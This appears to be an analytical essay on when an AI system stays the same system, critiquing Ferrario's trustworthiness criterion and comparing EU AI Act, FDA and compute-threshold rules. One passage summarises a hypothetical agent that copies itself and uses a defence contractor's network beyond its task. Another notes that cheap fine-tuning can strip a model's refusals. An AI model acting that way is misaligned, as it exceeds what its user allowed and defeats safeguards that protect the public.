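The most practical case in Ferrario's 2026 paper also requires only that two systems have the same grade. Authorities want to buy biometric identification systems for two airports, and a vendor offers systems A and B, which use the same open-source models to find and classify faces. A is faster and costs far more. The authorities consider the two the same, since passengers are queuing anyway and a faster result doesn't help them. The vendor points to its own index of "system operational adequacy", on which A scores higher. Ferrario answers that if speed is among the contracts of both systems,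 they are identical whenever their levels on the index are equal.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that A and B are two systems. To judge whether A is worth its price, the authorities need to know whether B would serve them equally well.

### One more error in a thousand

Under the toy function, a fall in accuracy from 0.900 to 0.899 lowers the level from 1 to 0.5, and the system ceases to exist. A rise from 0.91 to 0.99 leaves the level at 1, although it cuts errors per 1,000 images from 90 to 10.

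The hospital could hardly detect the smaller change, because measuring an accuracy near 0.9 to within 0.0005, with 95% confidence, would take about 1.4 million images. If the tool were close to the boundary, the hospital would never know whether it still had the tool it bought.

Ferrario replies that designers can define the level so that small variations don't affect it. This works for a tool in the middle of a plateau, but any function with more than one plateau has a boundary between them. The hospital could lower the level only when accuracy drops below 0.88 and raise it again only above 0.90, so that random fluctuations would rarely change it. But two tools with an accuracy of 0.89 could then have different levels, depending on whether they had last been above 0.90 or below 0.88.

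Sharp boundaries are acceptable for decisions. Many countries let people vote from the day they turn 18 because the law has to draw the line somewhere, even though nobody's judgment improves overnight and each voter is still the same person. Likewise, a hospital can decide to retest a tool whenever its accuracy falls below 0.9 without claiming that the tool has ceased to exist.

If trustworthiness determines a system's identity, an improvement makes it a different system, just as a decline does. For example, if an update raises the X-ray tool's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.92, its level rises from 0.5 to 1 and it becomes a different system. A vendor could then never keep a promise to repair a faulty tool, because a successful repair would replace the tool with another one.

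There is some reason to take note of improvements. A radiologist who has learned to double-check the tool's results on small tumours may waste time after the tool gets better at finding them. But the hospital can deal with this by telling her about the update.

Ferrario can't solve the problem by requiring only that the level of trustworthiness doesn't fall. A tool with a level of 1 is at least as trustworthy as one with a level of 0.5, but the reverse is false, whereas if one system is identical to another, the second is also identical to the first. Ferrario's 2026 discussion of which changes in level should lead to a new assessment gives only declines as examples. That is sensible advice for a regulator, but it treats rises and falls differently, while his criterion treats them alike.

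### The repaired app and the reassembled watch

Ferrario's criterion for persistence compares a system at two moments and contains no condition on the time between them. If the X-ray tool has a level of 1 in January, 0.5 in March and 1 again in June, by this criterion the tool in June is the same as the tool in January, but neither is the same as the tool in March.

Two of Ferrario's examples contradict this. In one, a company sells an app that plans workouts from users' fitness data. Months after the release, its engineers find a bug that has been giving some users less effective plans, and the app's level of trustworthiness declines. They replace the model with a more advanced one, keep the trustworthiness profile, and confirm through tests that the level is back where it started. The marketing team wants to relaunch the app as a new product with a higher fee. Ferrario considers this justified,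 at least metaphysically, because the app "did not persist". But its techno-function, profile and level are the same as at the release, so by his written criterion it is the same app.

The other example is a watch that someone takes apart and reassembles. Ferrario says that the gears on the table constitute the watch he once wore but are not identical with it, which is plausible. He then says that the reassembled watch is a different watch, however soon it is put back together. He compares this to retraining an AI system whose level of trustworthiness has dropped.

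One remark in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* bears on these verdicts but doesn't seem to explain them. Ferrario writes that his criteria rely on continuous "functional and operational" paths through time, with equal conditions at the endpoints. The app seems to have such a path, since it planned workouts under the same contracts throughout, and its endpoints are equal. The path is broken only if the trustworthiness level must also stay the same along the way, and Ferrario doesn't say that.

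His appendix suggests the opposite. There he states all three conditions only for the two times, and warns that conditions on levels over a whole interval can easily fail to be transitive. The verdicts on the app and the watch therefore don't follow from the criterion.

The theory can be repaired so that they do. Under the new criterion, x(t₁) =φ x(t₂) would hold if and only if x belongs to φ, has the same profile and has the same level at every moment from t₁ to t₂. This relation is transitive, since a level that stays constant from January to March and from March to June stays constant from January to June. The warning in the appendix doesn't apply, because it is about conditions that limit the distance between levels.

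However, the repair causes trouble as soon as there is a second copy. Consider the levels of the X-ray tool at two hospitals:

| | January | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital's copy | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second hospital's copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two copies have equal levels in January and again in June, so they are the same system as each other in both months. The second copy's level never changes, so it is the same system in June as in January. By transitivity, the first copy is also the same system in June as in January. But under the repaired criterion it is not, because its level dropped in March.

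To remove the contradiction, Ferrario would also have to require that two copies have had equal levels of trustworthiness at every moment since deployment. This resembles the strictest relation in his later work, which requires the entire histories of two systems to correspond. The result is consistent but not very useful, because two copies with the same software, contracts and performance would count as different forever if one had been less trustworthy for a month.

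It would be better to keep the criterion as Ferrario wrote it and give up the two verdicts. Most people would say that the owner of the watch got her watch back. Users of the fitness app would be surprised to pay more because the company had finally delivered what it originally promised. Keeping the criterion does mean that a system can stop existing and then exist again, which Ferrario wants to avoid. This is not a problem if the criterion is about grades, since a tool can lose a grade and regain it, as a restaurant can with a star.

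### Who answers for a system that no longer exists

In March, when the first hospital's copy has a trustworthiness level of 0.5, it misses a patient's tumour. Under Ferrario's criterion, the tool the hospital bought does not miss the tumour, because that tool no longer exists. The vendor might try to use this as a defence.

This defence is poor because responsibility for a tool lies with people, and the vendor and the hospital are still there. A driver who lets her brakes wear out has to answer for the accident, whether or not the car still counts as the same car. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) describes a similar defence by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could book a flight after his grandmother's death and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.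 In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

It may be harder to find out which system did the damage. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI agent improve her internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

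Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity the law needs in such cases. "Thin" identity connects each action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out AI agents that persist and have coherent goals, so that the law can also give incentives to the agents themselves.

Ferrario's criterion provides neither. For thin identity, an investigator has to know which copy of the X-ray tool read the patient's image. If the copies at two hospitals have equal levels of trustworthiness, they are one system under the criterion, even though only one received her image. A log of the time, hospital and serial number would be more useful.

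Using this criterion for thick identity would create a bad incentive, because an agent that owed damages could become a different system by letting its performance drop below a threshold. Arbel and colleagues propose instead that AIs act through "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run, which can hold property and be sued. Every action of an A-corp would carry its digital certificate, so the debt would stay with the company even if the AIs running it changed.

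### Parts, paths and files

Other criteria of identity give different results for the same cases:

| Case | Ferrario's written criterion | Same parts | Continuous material path and same function | Same weight file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two warehouse machines with equal levels | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| X-ray tool retrained, level unchanged | Same | Different | Same | Different |
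| X-ray tool's accuracy falls to 0.86, software unchanged | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Fitness app repaired with a new model | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| Watch reassembled from its own parts | Same | Same | Same, if loose parts count | Not applicable |

Judging identity by sameness of parts gives the right answer about the warehouse, but it implies that every retraining ends a system. It is also too lenient, because the gears on the table are the same parts as the watch. Anyone who uses this criterion must either call the heap a watch or add a condition about how the parts fit together.

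Under the third criterion in the table, which *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* attributes to Wiggins, two members of a kind are identical if and only if a continuous material path connects them and they perform the same function. This matches what most people would say in all five cases. There are two warehouse machines because nobody can trace one back to the other. The X-ray tool with an accuracy of 0.86 is the same tool the hospital bought, and the hospital would complain to the vendor that it now works worse.

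Wiggins's criterion is less suited to software because software moves by copying. If copying breaks the path, the X-ray tool becomes a new tool whenever the hospital moves it to another server. If copying preserves it, the copies at two hospitals are both identical with the vendor's original, and therefore with each other, which is the warehouse problem again. A defender could say that copying preserves identity only if someone deletes the old copy, but then whether the hospital still has its old tool would depend on whether an employee had deleted files from another machine.

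Engineers usually rely on records to tell whether two systems are the same. A machine-learning model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and two people can check within seconds whether they have the same weight file. This check is precise but covers only part of a system. The airport systems A and B use the same models and still differ in speed and interface. Comparing records can also be too strict. *Why a computer program is a functional whole* (2020) discusses programs translated line by line from one programming language into another, which have different code but the same logic.

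Version numbers are weaker evidence than files that two systems are the same. *Why a computer program is a functional whole* distinguishes identity criteria, which concern what a thing is like, from identification criteria, which are typically a single label that someone assigns. A vendor can give a new number to an unchanged tool, or keep the old number after a major update.

Labels can still end up serving as a criterion without anyone deciding that they should. The hospital might adopt Ferrario's criterion as its official rule but use a database that starts a new error record whenever the version number changes. If the vendor then corrects a spelling mistake on the screen and renames version 4.1 as 4.2, the database will start a new record as if the tool were new, although it is the same tool under the official rule. This can happen even though every entry in the database is correct.

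Case shows how an auditor can prove that software doesn't follow the official rule, by finding one pair of records that the rule assigns to the same thing but the software assigns to different things. Finding no such pair is less conclusive, because new information about a tool's history can show that records are about the same thing when they had seemed to be about different things.

### Memory and character

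For systems that talk with people, sameness may depend on memory and character. Natangelo proposes that an assistant remains the same interlocutor only if it keeps five things over time: its memory of what matters, its goals, its ability to correct its own mistakes, its style and opinions, and its role. In one of his examples, a user mentions a food allergy in the first session and asks for help planning meals in the fifth. An assistant with the right kind of memory would account for the allergy without a reminder.

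An assistant could lose all its information about a user overnight and still answer general questions as well as before. If its contracts concern only the quality of its answers, it is the same system by Ferrario's criterion, but the user has lost the assistant that had that information.

Ferrario could add a contract under which the assistant must take a known allergy into account in, say, 99% of later sessions. Forgetting would then affect the assistant's level of trustworthiness. But another copy that remembered a different user's allergies equally well would have the same level. The user also cares whose conversations the assistant remembers, and the level measures only how well it remembers.

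Philosophers who take this approach disagree about what persists. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the interlocutor is a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than a model or hardware. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, hardware is a poor candidate because successive replies may come from computers in different states. A service may also switch from a standard model to a reasoning model mid-conversation. Chalmers holds that the interlocutor survives the switch because the new model takes over the context, whereas *Where is the Mind?* favours the view that each model's part of the conversation belongs to a different individual.

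Jonathan Birch goes further and argues that no persisting mind corresponds to the character the user talks to, because several models may produce that character. Keeling and Street (2026) argue instead that a character can be psychologically continuous even if several model instances take turns producing it.

There may be no single right answer to whether two equally trustworthy systems are the same. *The Artificial Self* argues that one can coherently draw the boundary of an AI's identity around the instance, the model or the persona. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on chatbots that imitate particular people, treats identity as a matter of degree that depends on the observer and the test as well as the system. For example, a friend may notice within minutes that a chatbot is not the person it imitates, while a stranger may never notice.

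This helps little with the X-ray tool or the sorting machines, which have no character and don't need to remember anyone. But a criterion based on memory suits a companion or a tutor much better than one based on accuracy.

### Four grades of trustworthy copy

A bank that retrains a credit-scoring model may not care whether the result is the same model. It wants to know whether its reasons for trusting the old model carry over to the new one. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, address this question with three models:

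- M1 is the original. It performs well, but it discriminates against some groups by ethnicity and marital status.
- M2 learns from the same historical data with different settings.
- M3 is the original model trained again on data from a local branch, for use in a different location.

They call M2 and M3 copies of M1 in a broad sense, and compare the probabilities that the models give for the same applicant. Let fᵢ be the probability that the original gives to result i, and gᵢ the probability that the copy gives to it. Someone first decides which results are relevant. The copy is then

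- Justifiably Trustworthy if gᵢ = fᵢ for every result
- Equally Trustworthy if gᵢ = fᵢ for every relevant result
- Weakly Trustworthy if gᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every relevant result, and both models give a probability above zero to the same results
- Almost Trustworthy if gᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every relevant result.

The last two notions are precautionary. For example, if a copy slightly overestimates the chance of severe hepatitis, doctors may still be willing to use it to decide who needs further tests.

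With invented figures for one applicant, and default as the only relevant result, the copies might compare with M1 as follows:

| Result | M1 | M2 | M3 | M3, if the branch has no data on late payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays on time | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Repays late | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Defaults | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Relation to M1 | (the original) | Equally and Weakly Trustworthy | Weakly Trustworthy | Almost Trustworthy |

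M2 would be Justifiably Trustworthy only if all three of its figures matched M1's.

M3 is a Weakly Trustworthy copy of M1, but M1 is not a Weakly Trustworthy copy of M3, because M1 gives default a lower probability. Since the relation is not symmetric, it cannot be a criterion of identity. The asymmetry is useful to the bank, however, because becoming more cautious has different consequences from becoming less cautious. Ferrario's requirement of equal levels does not distinguish between the two changes.

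Ceragioli and Primiero's comparison is also more detailed than Ferrario's. Suppose two models each predict correctly for 900 of 1,000 applicants but are wrong about different people. Both have an accuracy of 0.9 and therefore the same level under the toy function, yet they disagree about 200 applicants, each of whom one model would accept and the other reject. Ceragioli and Primiero's definitions for groups require the condition to hold for every applicant, so neither model is a Justifiably Trustworthy copy of the other.

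The results depend on whose interests determine which outcome is relevant. A lender worries about defaults, so it can accept M3. The applicant would prefer "repays on time" as the relevant outcome. M2 is still Weakly Trustworthy in that case, since it raises the probability of repaying on time from 0.70 to 0.75, but M3 lowers it to 0.65 and fails all four tests.

Weak Trustworthiness also sets no limit on how cautious a copy may be. A copy that gave this applicant a 98% chance of default and a 1% chance of each other result would still be Weakly Trustworthy for the lender. Copies of copies can reach such figures gradually. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two series of copies can start from models that agree exactly and never agree again, although each copy is Weakly Trustworthy relative to the one before. In their proof, the first series moves half of the probability of an irrelevant result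 to a relevant one at each step, and the second moves a third. If both start from M1's figures and move probability from "repays late" to "defaults", after two steps the chance of default rises from 10% to 25% in the first series and to 21% in the second.

A bank could prevent this by adding an upper limit and comparing every new copy with M1 itself. It would still have to ask whether M1 is a good standard. Suppose M1 gives a divorced applicant a 25% chance of default, although only 10% of divorced applicants like her default. An exact copy repeats the error and is Justifiably Trustworthy. If the branch's data correct the error, so that M3 gives her a 10% chance, M3 fails all four tests for default.

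## How the law decides whether a changed system is still the same

A bank that corrects how its credit-scoring model treats divorced applicants also has to find out whether the law requires it to reassess the system. In the EU, this depends on whether the correction is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. If it is, the corrected system legally counts as a new one, even if the bank considers it the same system.

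### Assessment, monitoring and modification

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of a use that the Act itself lists, such as scoring credit, ranking job applicants, sorting emergency patients or identifying people by their faces. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them. The X-ray tool belongs here because it is a medical device. Three duties apply over the life of a high-risk system:

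1. Before the system goes on the market, the provider completes a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also states the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use.
2. While the system is in use, the provider collects and analyses data on its performance, to check that it still meets the requirements. This is post-market monitoring.
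3. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment.

The requirements owe much to the 2019 guidelines, but they are now binding.

Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in service is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that the result should count as a new AI system. The recital is broader than the article because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. If the vendor moves the X-ray tool to another operating system and it works exactly as before, it might be a new system under the recital, though not under the article. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't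 override its articles.

The exemption for planned changes matters most for systems that keep learning. Under Article 43(4), a change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The vendor of the X-ray tool could state there that it will retrain the tool every three months and release only versions that find at least 90% of tumours. If the vendor retrained the tool within those limits, the hospital would legally still have the same system.

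*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives examples of how hard the definition is to apply. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the system for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the initial assessment didn't cover these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. (Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared.)

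The answer is much less clear if the department makes only one smaller change. It might use the system for all advertised jobs, or retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its performance between demographic groups. Or it might use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which would change who gets interviews without changing the code or the training data.

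Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The retailer could therefore take on these duties even though it only meant to adjust the system.

### The timetable in December 2026

The main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July.

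| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses that the Act lists |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The timing of the monitoring duty is confusing. The postponement covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the general duties of providers, but the article on monitoring is in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as applicable to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026, which fits the wording of the postponement. However, monitoring is meant to check compliance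 with requirements that don't apply to these products until August 2028, so for now a provider has little to check against.

Providers also lack official guidance. Ferrario expected the Commission to issue a template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose one and called for a voluntary template by September 2027. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both the template and guidelines on substantial modification among the documents the Commission plans to publish. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published either.

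The Omnibus contains a separate test of sameness for older systems. A system that was on the market before the high-risk rules apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the rules apply, it can keep selling units of the same "type and model" under the exemption.

Suppose the vendor sells its first X-ray tool in May 2028. In 2031, it can still sell copies to private hospitals without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although the law on medical devices continues to apply. If it replaces the network with a better one in 2029, that may well be a significant change of design, in which case the new version would have to comply in full. If new scanners reduce the tool's accuracy to 0.86, the design is the same and the exemption continues. The vendor therefore has a reason not to change an old design, even if it could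 improve the tool.

### Ferrario's reading of the Act

Ferrario argues that these rules implicitly contain a test of persistence close to his own. The intended purpose corresponds to the techno-function, and the requirements in the conformity assessment to the trustworthiness profile. Monitoring shows how well the system keeps its profile, and a substantial modification marks the point where the old system ends.

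Ferrario acknowledges that his criterion and the Act differ in two ways. His criterion gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a system to persist, while the Act gives only a sufficient condition for a system to be new. The Act also has no formula for a level of trustworthiness, but its recitals refer to a "high level of trustworthiness" and it requires providers to report measures of accuracy. Ferrario takes these as signs that his level function would fit the Act.

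The correspondence between purpose and techno-function is imperfect, because a system's purpose can change while its techno-function stays the same. Schnurr describes a company that turns a general-purpose chat system into a tool that filters CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose, although the chat system is technically the same and still generates text from prompts. Ferrario grants that generative systems need more care, and recommends that providers also document what users can do with a system and which social roles it may take on. That would help, but it moves the test away from techno-function and towards use, which is already the Act's criterion.

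### The retrained triage system

In Ferrario's example of persistence, a hospital uses a system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. A respiratory disease breaks out, mainly among older people, and the new patients don't resemble those in the training data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. The provider also adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and explanations of what would have had to be different for a patient to get high priority. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make their own changes without the provider's direct supervision.

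The system's accuracy stays stable, but a review of patient records shows that its explanations have become trivial, so doctors can't use them when they talk with families. Many clinicians want a full reassessment. The provider, which has licensed the system to twelve institutions, insists that it is still the same system.

Ferrario sides with the clinicians. The fairness constraints and the explanations change the profile, and the retraining probably reflects a fall in the trustworthiness level. The system therefore doesn't persist, unless the contracts provided for the changes and the level function allows for the fall. He describes accuracy as stable, so the verdict depends mostly on the profile.

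But a fairness constraint is a technique, and adding one doesn't always add a contract. If the system already had a contract to recognise 95% of critically ill patients in every age group, the constraint is just a new way of meeting that contract. The profile changes only if none of the existing contracts covered age.

The AI Act requires a closer look at each change:

| Change | Probable result under the AI Act |
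|---|---|
| Overnight retraining | Same system if the provider planned it and performance stays within the planned limits |
| Fairness constraints | New system if they were unplanned and affect a requirement, such as accuracy |
| Explanations | New system if they were unplanned and make it harder for staff to oversee the system |
| Changes by the hospital's engineers | If substantial, a new system with the hospital as its provider |

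The last row could be expensive for the hospital. Ferrario's criterion has no counterpart to it, because it compares systems regardless of who changed them. The other eleven institutions may have received the provider's updates, but not the engineers' changes. An investigator would need a record of which changes each institution received to find out whether its patients are at risk.

A system can also stop complying while its overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 critically ill patients in a year, 400 of them over 75. Before the updates, the system gives high priority to 380 of the older patients and 570 of the others. Afterwards, the figures are 360 and 590. It recognises 95% of critically ill patients both times, but 20 more patients over 75 wait too long. If the provider declared a 95% rate for every age group, the system no longer meets its declared performance.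 Its trustworthiness level falls unless the level function lets the gain among younger patients make up for the loss among older ones.

### Strengths that offset weaknesses

Under the Act, a high-risk system has to meet every requirement that applies to it, so an extremely accurate X-ray tool still fails if nobody can oversee it properly. Ferrario's combined level, by contrast, can allow a strength in one property to make up for a weakness in another.

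The update that turned tool A into tool C lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85 but left the average unchanged. If the average is the level and the profile is the same, the hospital has the same tool by Ferrario's criterion. But under the Act, the update would be a substantial modification if the vendor had declared an accuracy of at least 0.90 and hadn't planned the change.

The law also involves trade-offs, which a defender of the combined level can cite. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to strike a balance in how they fulfil them. A vendor can therefore accept slightly lower accuracy for the sake of fairness when it sets its thresholds. After that, doing better on one threshold doesn't make it acceptable for the tool to fall below another.

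Ferrario could bring his theory into line with the law by choosing a level function that equals 1 if the system meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. But then there would be no reason to have a combined level, since a list of the requirements the system meets would contain the same information and more.

### Planned changes and unplanned declines

The two tests also differ on planned improvements. If the vendor planned the retraining that raises the X-ray tool's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.92, the tool legally remains the same system, but by Ferrario's criterion, with the toy function, it becomes a different one. His exception for changes the contracts provided for doesn't apply, because it covers changes in the profile, not a jump in the level.

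The legal exemption also means that comparing two versions can't always show whether they are the same system. Suppose two vendors sell identical tools, and both replace the network with the same larger one, which radiologists find harder to interpret. One vendor described and tested the replacement in its initial assessment, while the other didn't anticipate it. The first vendor still has its old system, but the second may have a new one, even though the updated tools are also identical.

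This gives providers what Schnurr calls a strategic choice. A broad initial assessment takes more work but avoids later reassessments. An authority has to make sure that such a plan sets real limits. Otherwise, a vendor could describe almost any future change in a sentence and never need another assessment.

A more basic difference is that a substantial modification requires somebody to change the system. If new scanners reduce the X-ray tool's accuracy to 0.86, nobody has modified the tool. If it no longer complies, the provider has to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. These duties make sense only if the faulty tool is still the one the provider sold. Ferrario's criterion implies that the tool the provider sold no longer exists. He also suggests that a lasting decline should lead to a new conformity assessment. Under the Act, it leads to a repair, and a new assessment follows only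 if the repair is itself a substantial modification.

His criterion covers one kind of case that the legal definition misses. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and system C uses it to set how sensitive its alarms are after the operation. System D helps allocate beds, partly using C's results. A's provider then recalibrates it on newer data, as planned, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

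Suppose the update reclassifies 60 of every 1,000 patients from high risk to low risk. System C now needs worse measurements before it raises an alarm for these 60 patients, so it may miss some who are deteriorating. Nobody has changed C, and the change to A was planned, so there may be no substantial modification of any system. A test based on trustworthiness levels would detect the decline in C.

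Monitoring under the Act could also reveal the problem, since Article 72 requires providers, where relevant, to analyse how their system interacts with others. But the provider of C would need to know that A had changed. The example supports the argument in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) that trustworthiness belongs to a network of people and systems, not to the artefact alone. If that is right, an unchanged profile and level for A don't show that patients are as safe as before.

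### Two airports and a three-step audit

Ferrario also claims that the Act has no test for whether two systems are the same at a given time. Authorities may need such a test after a serious incident, to decide whether to order corrections to similar systems. They may also need it when a reseller offers a system under another name, or when a public buyer compares two bids.

Other EU laws partly address this question. The manufacturer of a medical device can use clinical data from another device if it shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent. A company can skip certain tests of a medicine that is "essentially similar" to an authorised one. Ferrario objects that such terms are imprecise and that these laws compare whole products rather than the AI inside them.

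The EU's AI Act doesn't define when two systems that exist at the same time count as the same system. The July 2026 amendment comes closer by treating units of the same type and model alike, but it does so only for the exemption for older systems, and it judges sameness by the design of the units.

To fill the gap, Ferrario proposes an audit in three steps:

1. Purpose: do both systems have the same intended purpose, including the people they are for and the conditions of use?
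2. Profile: do they have the same contracts, measurements, thresholds and aggregation rule?
3. Level: do their current measurements give the same trustworthiness level?

If any of the three answers is no, the auditor records why, and evidence about one system doesn't carry over to the other. If all three are yes, the auditor specifies which tests, documents and corrective actions people can reuse, and for how long.

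The two face-recognition systems for airports would pass the first step if both are for identifying passengers under the same conditions. They have been through identical tests of accuracy, robustness, safety and reliability, and differ mainly in speed. Suppose system A needs 0.3 seconds to return a result and the much cheaper system B needs 0.9. The outcome then depends on how the documents treat speed:

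| Treatment of speed | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| No contract covers it | Same |
| Both systems must respond within one second | Same |
| Only A has a contract for it | Different at step 2 |
| Both have a contract for it, and every gain in speed raises the level | Different at step 3 |

The vendor's index of "system operational adequacy" belongs in the last row, because A scores higher on it. If that index is used as the trustworthiness level, the criterion supports the vendor. The authorities win only if the level function leaves out differences in speed that don't matter to passengers.

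The audit makes this choice visible, which helps in a dispute, but providers write most of these documents. A provider that wants to charge more for A can score speed on a fine scale, and one that wants to reuse A's test results for B can set a one-second limit for both. The authorities could avoid the argument by stating in the tender that one second is fast enough and then buying the cheaper system.

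The audit is less suitable after an incident. A and B use the same open-source models, so if an attacker finds a pattern that fools A when printed on a pair of glasses, it will probably fool B as well, even if the systems have different levels. A third system with the same level as A but different models might be unaffected. An authority deciding which airports to warn should look for shared components first.

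### Change plans for medical AI in the United States

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

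According to FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan for AI software has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a new version fails the plan's tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

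A plan for the X-ray tool might allow retraining every three months, provided the tumour detection rate drops by no more than one percentage point each time. Under that condition alone, the rate could still fall from 95% to 87% in two years. Adding a floor of 90% prevents this. The FDA can accept small differences between versions while limiting how far they add up, because it doesn't have to treat similar versions as the same system.

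The FDA's approach is also relevant to the drifting copies that concerned Hatherley and Sparrow. A plan can cover both changes the manufacturer makes to every device and local changes that adapt a device to one hospital's patients. Two copies of the fracture tool could therefore have accuracies of 0.97 and 0.91, give the same patient different results, and still fall under one authorisation. That may be reasonable if both are good enough, but the surgeon needs to know the accuracy of her own hospital's copy, and she can infer from the authorisation only that it should be above the floor.

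American law also gives different answers for different purposes. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, competitors may compare their devices only with the version that the FDA originally authorised. The updated X-ray tool would therefore be the same device for the hospital that buys it, but not for a competitor looking for a predicate. Without this rule, each new device could be compared with the latest version of the one before, and the devices on the market could become very different from anything the FDA had examined.

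### Counting computation

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, has no single intended purpose against which an authority could compare a new version. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission therefore used computation as a guide to when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. The company becomes the provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead.

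Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Another company becomes a provider if it uses more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the model. A company that uses 4 × 10²⁴ operations to teach the model Finnish therefore becomes a provider, even if the model is as reliable and safe as before. If it instead uses 10²¹ operations to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, it is below the threshold by a factor of 3,000.

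The Commission intended computation as a proxy for significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is a poor proxy for trustworthiness, because a little training can undo a safeguard that took much more work to build. The test also allows changes to accumulate. If two companies modify a model in turn, each using a fifth of the original computation, neither becomes a provider, although together they have used two fifths.

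The rule does have practical advantages. A company can work out before it starts whether it will exceed the threshold, and the answer doesn't depend on which tests it chooses or how it weights the results. An authority can check the figure against the company's records. If the rule used a trustworthiness level instead, the company and the authority would first have to agree on how to calculate it.

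The same consideration explains why the AI Act and the FDA both use a test of whether somebody planned the change. A document can settle that fairly quickly, and the harder work of measuring the system is left to the assessment. Trustworthiness is better suited to that later stage, where the vendor has to show that the X-ray tool still finds enough tumours, in women as well as men. It also helps catch declines that no change log records, such as the one in the hospital's alarm system. In that case, the authority can order a repair as soon as the system's trustworthiness drops, without deciding whether the old system still exists.
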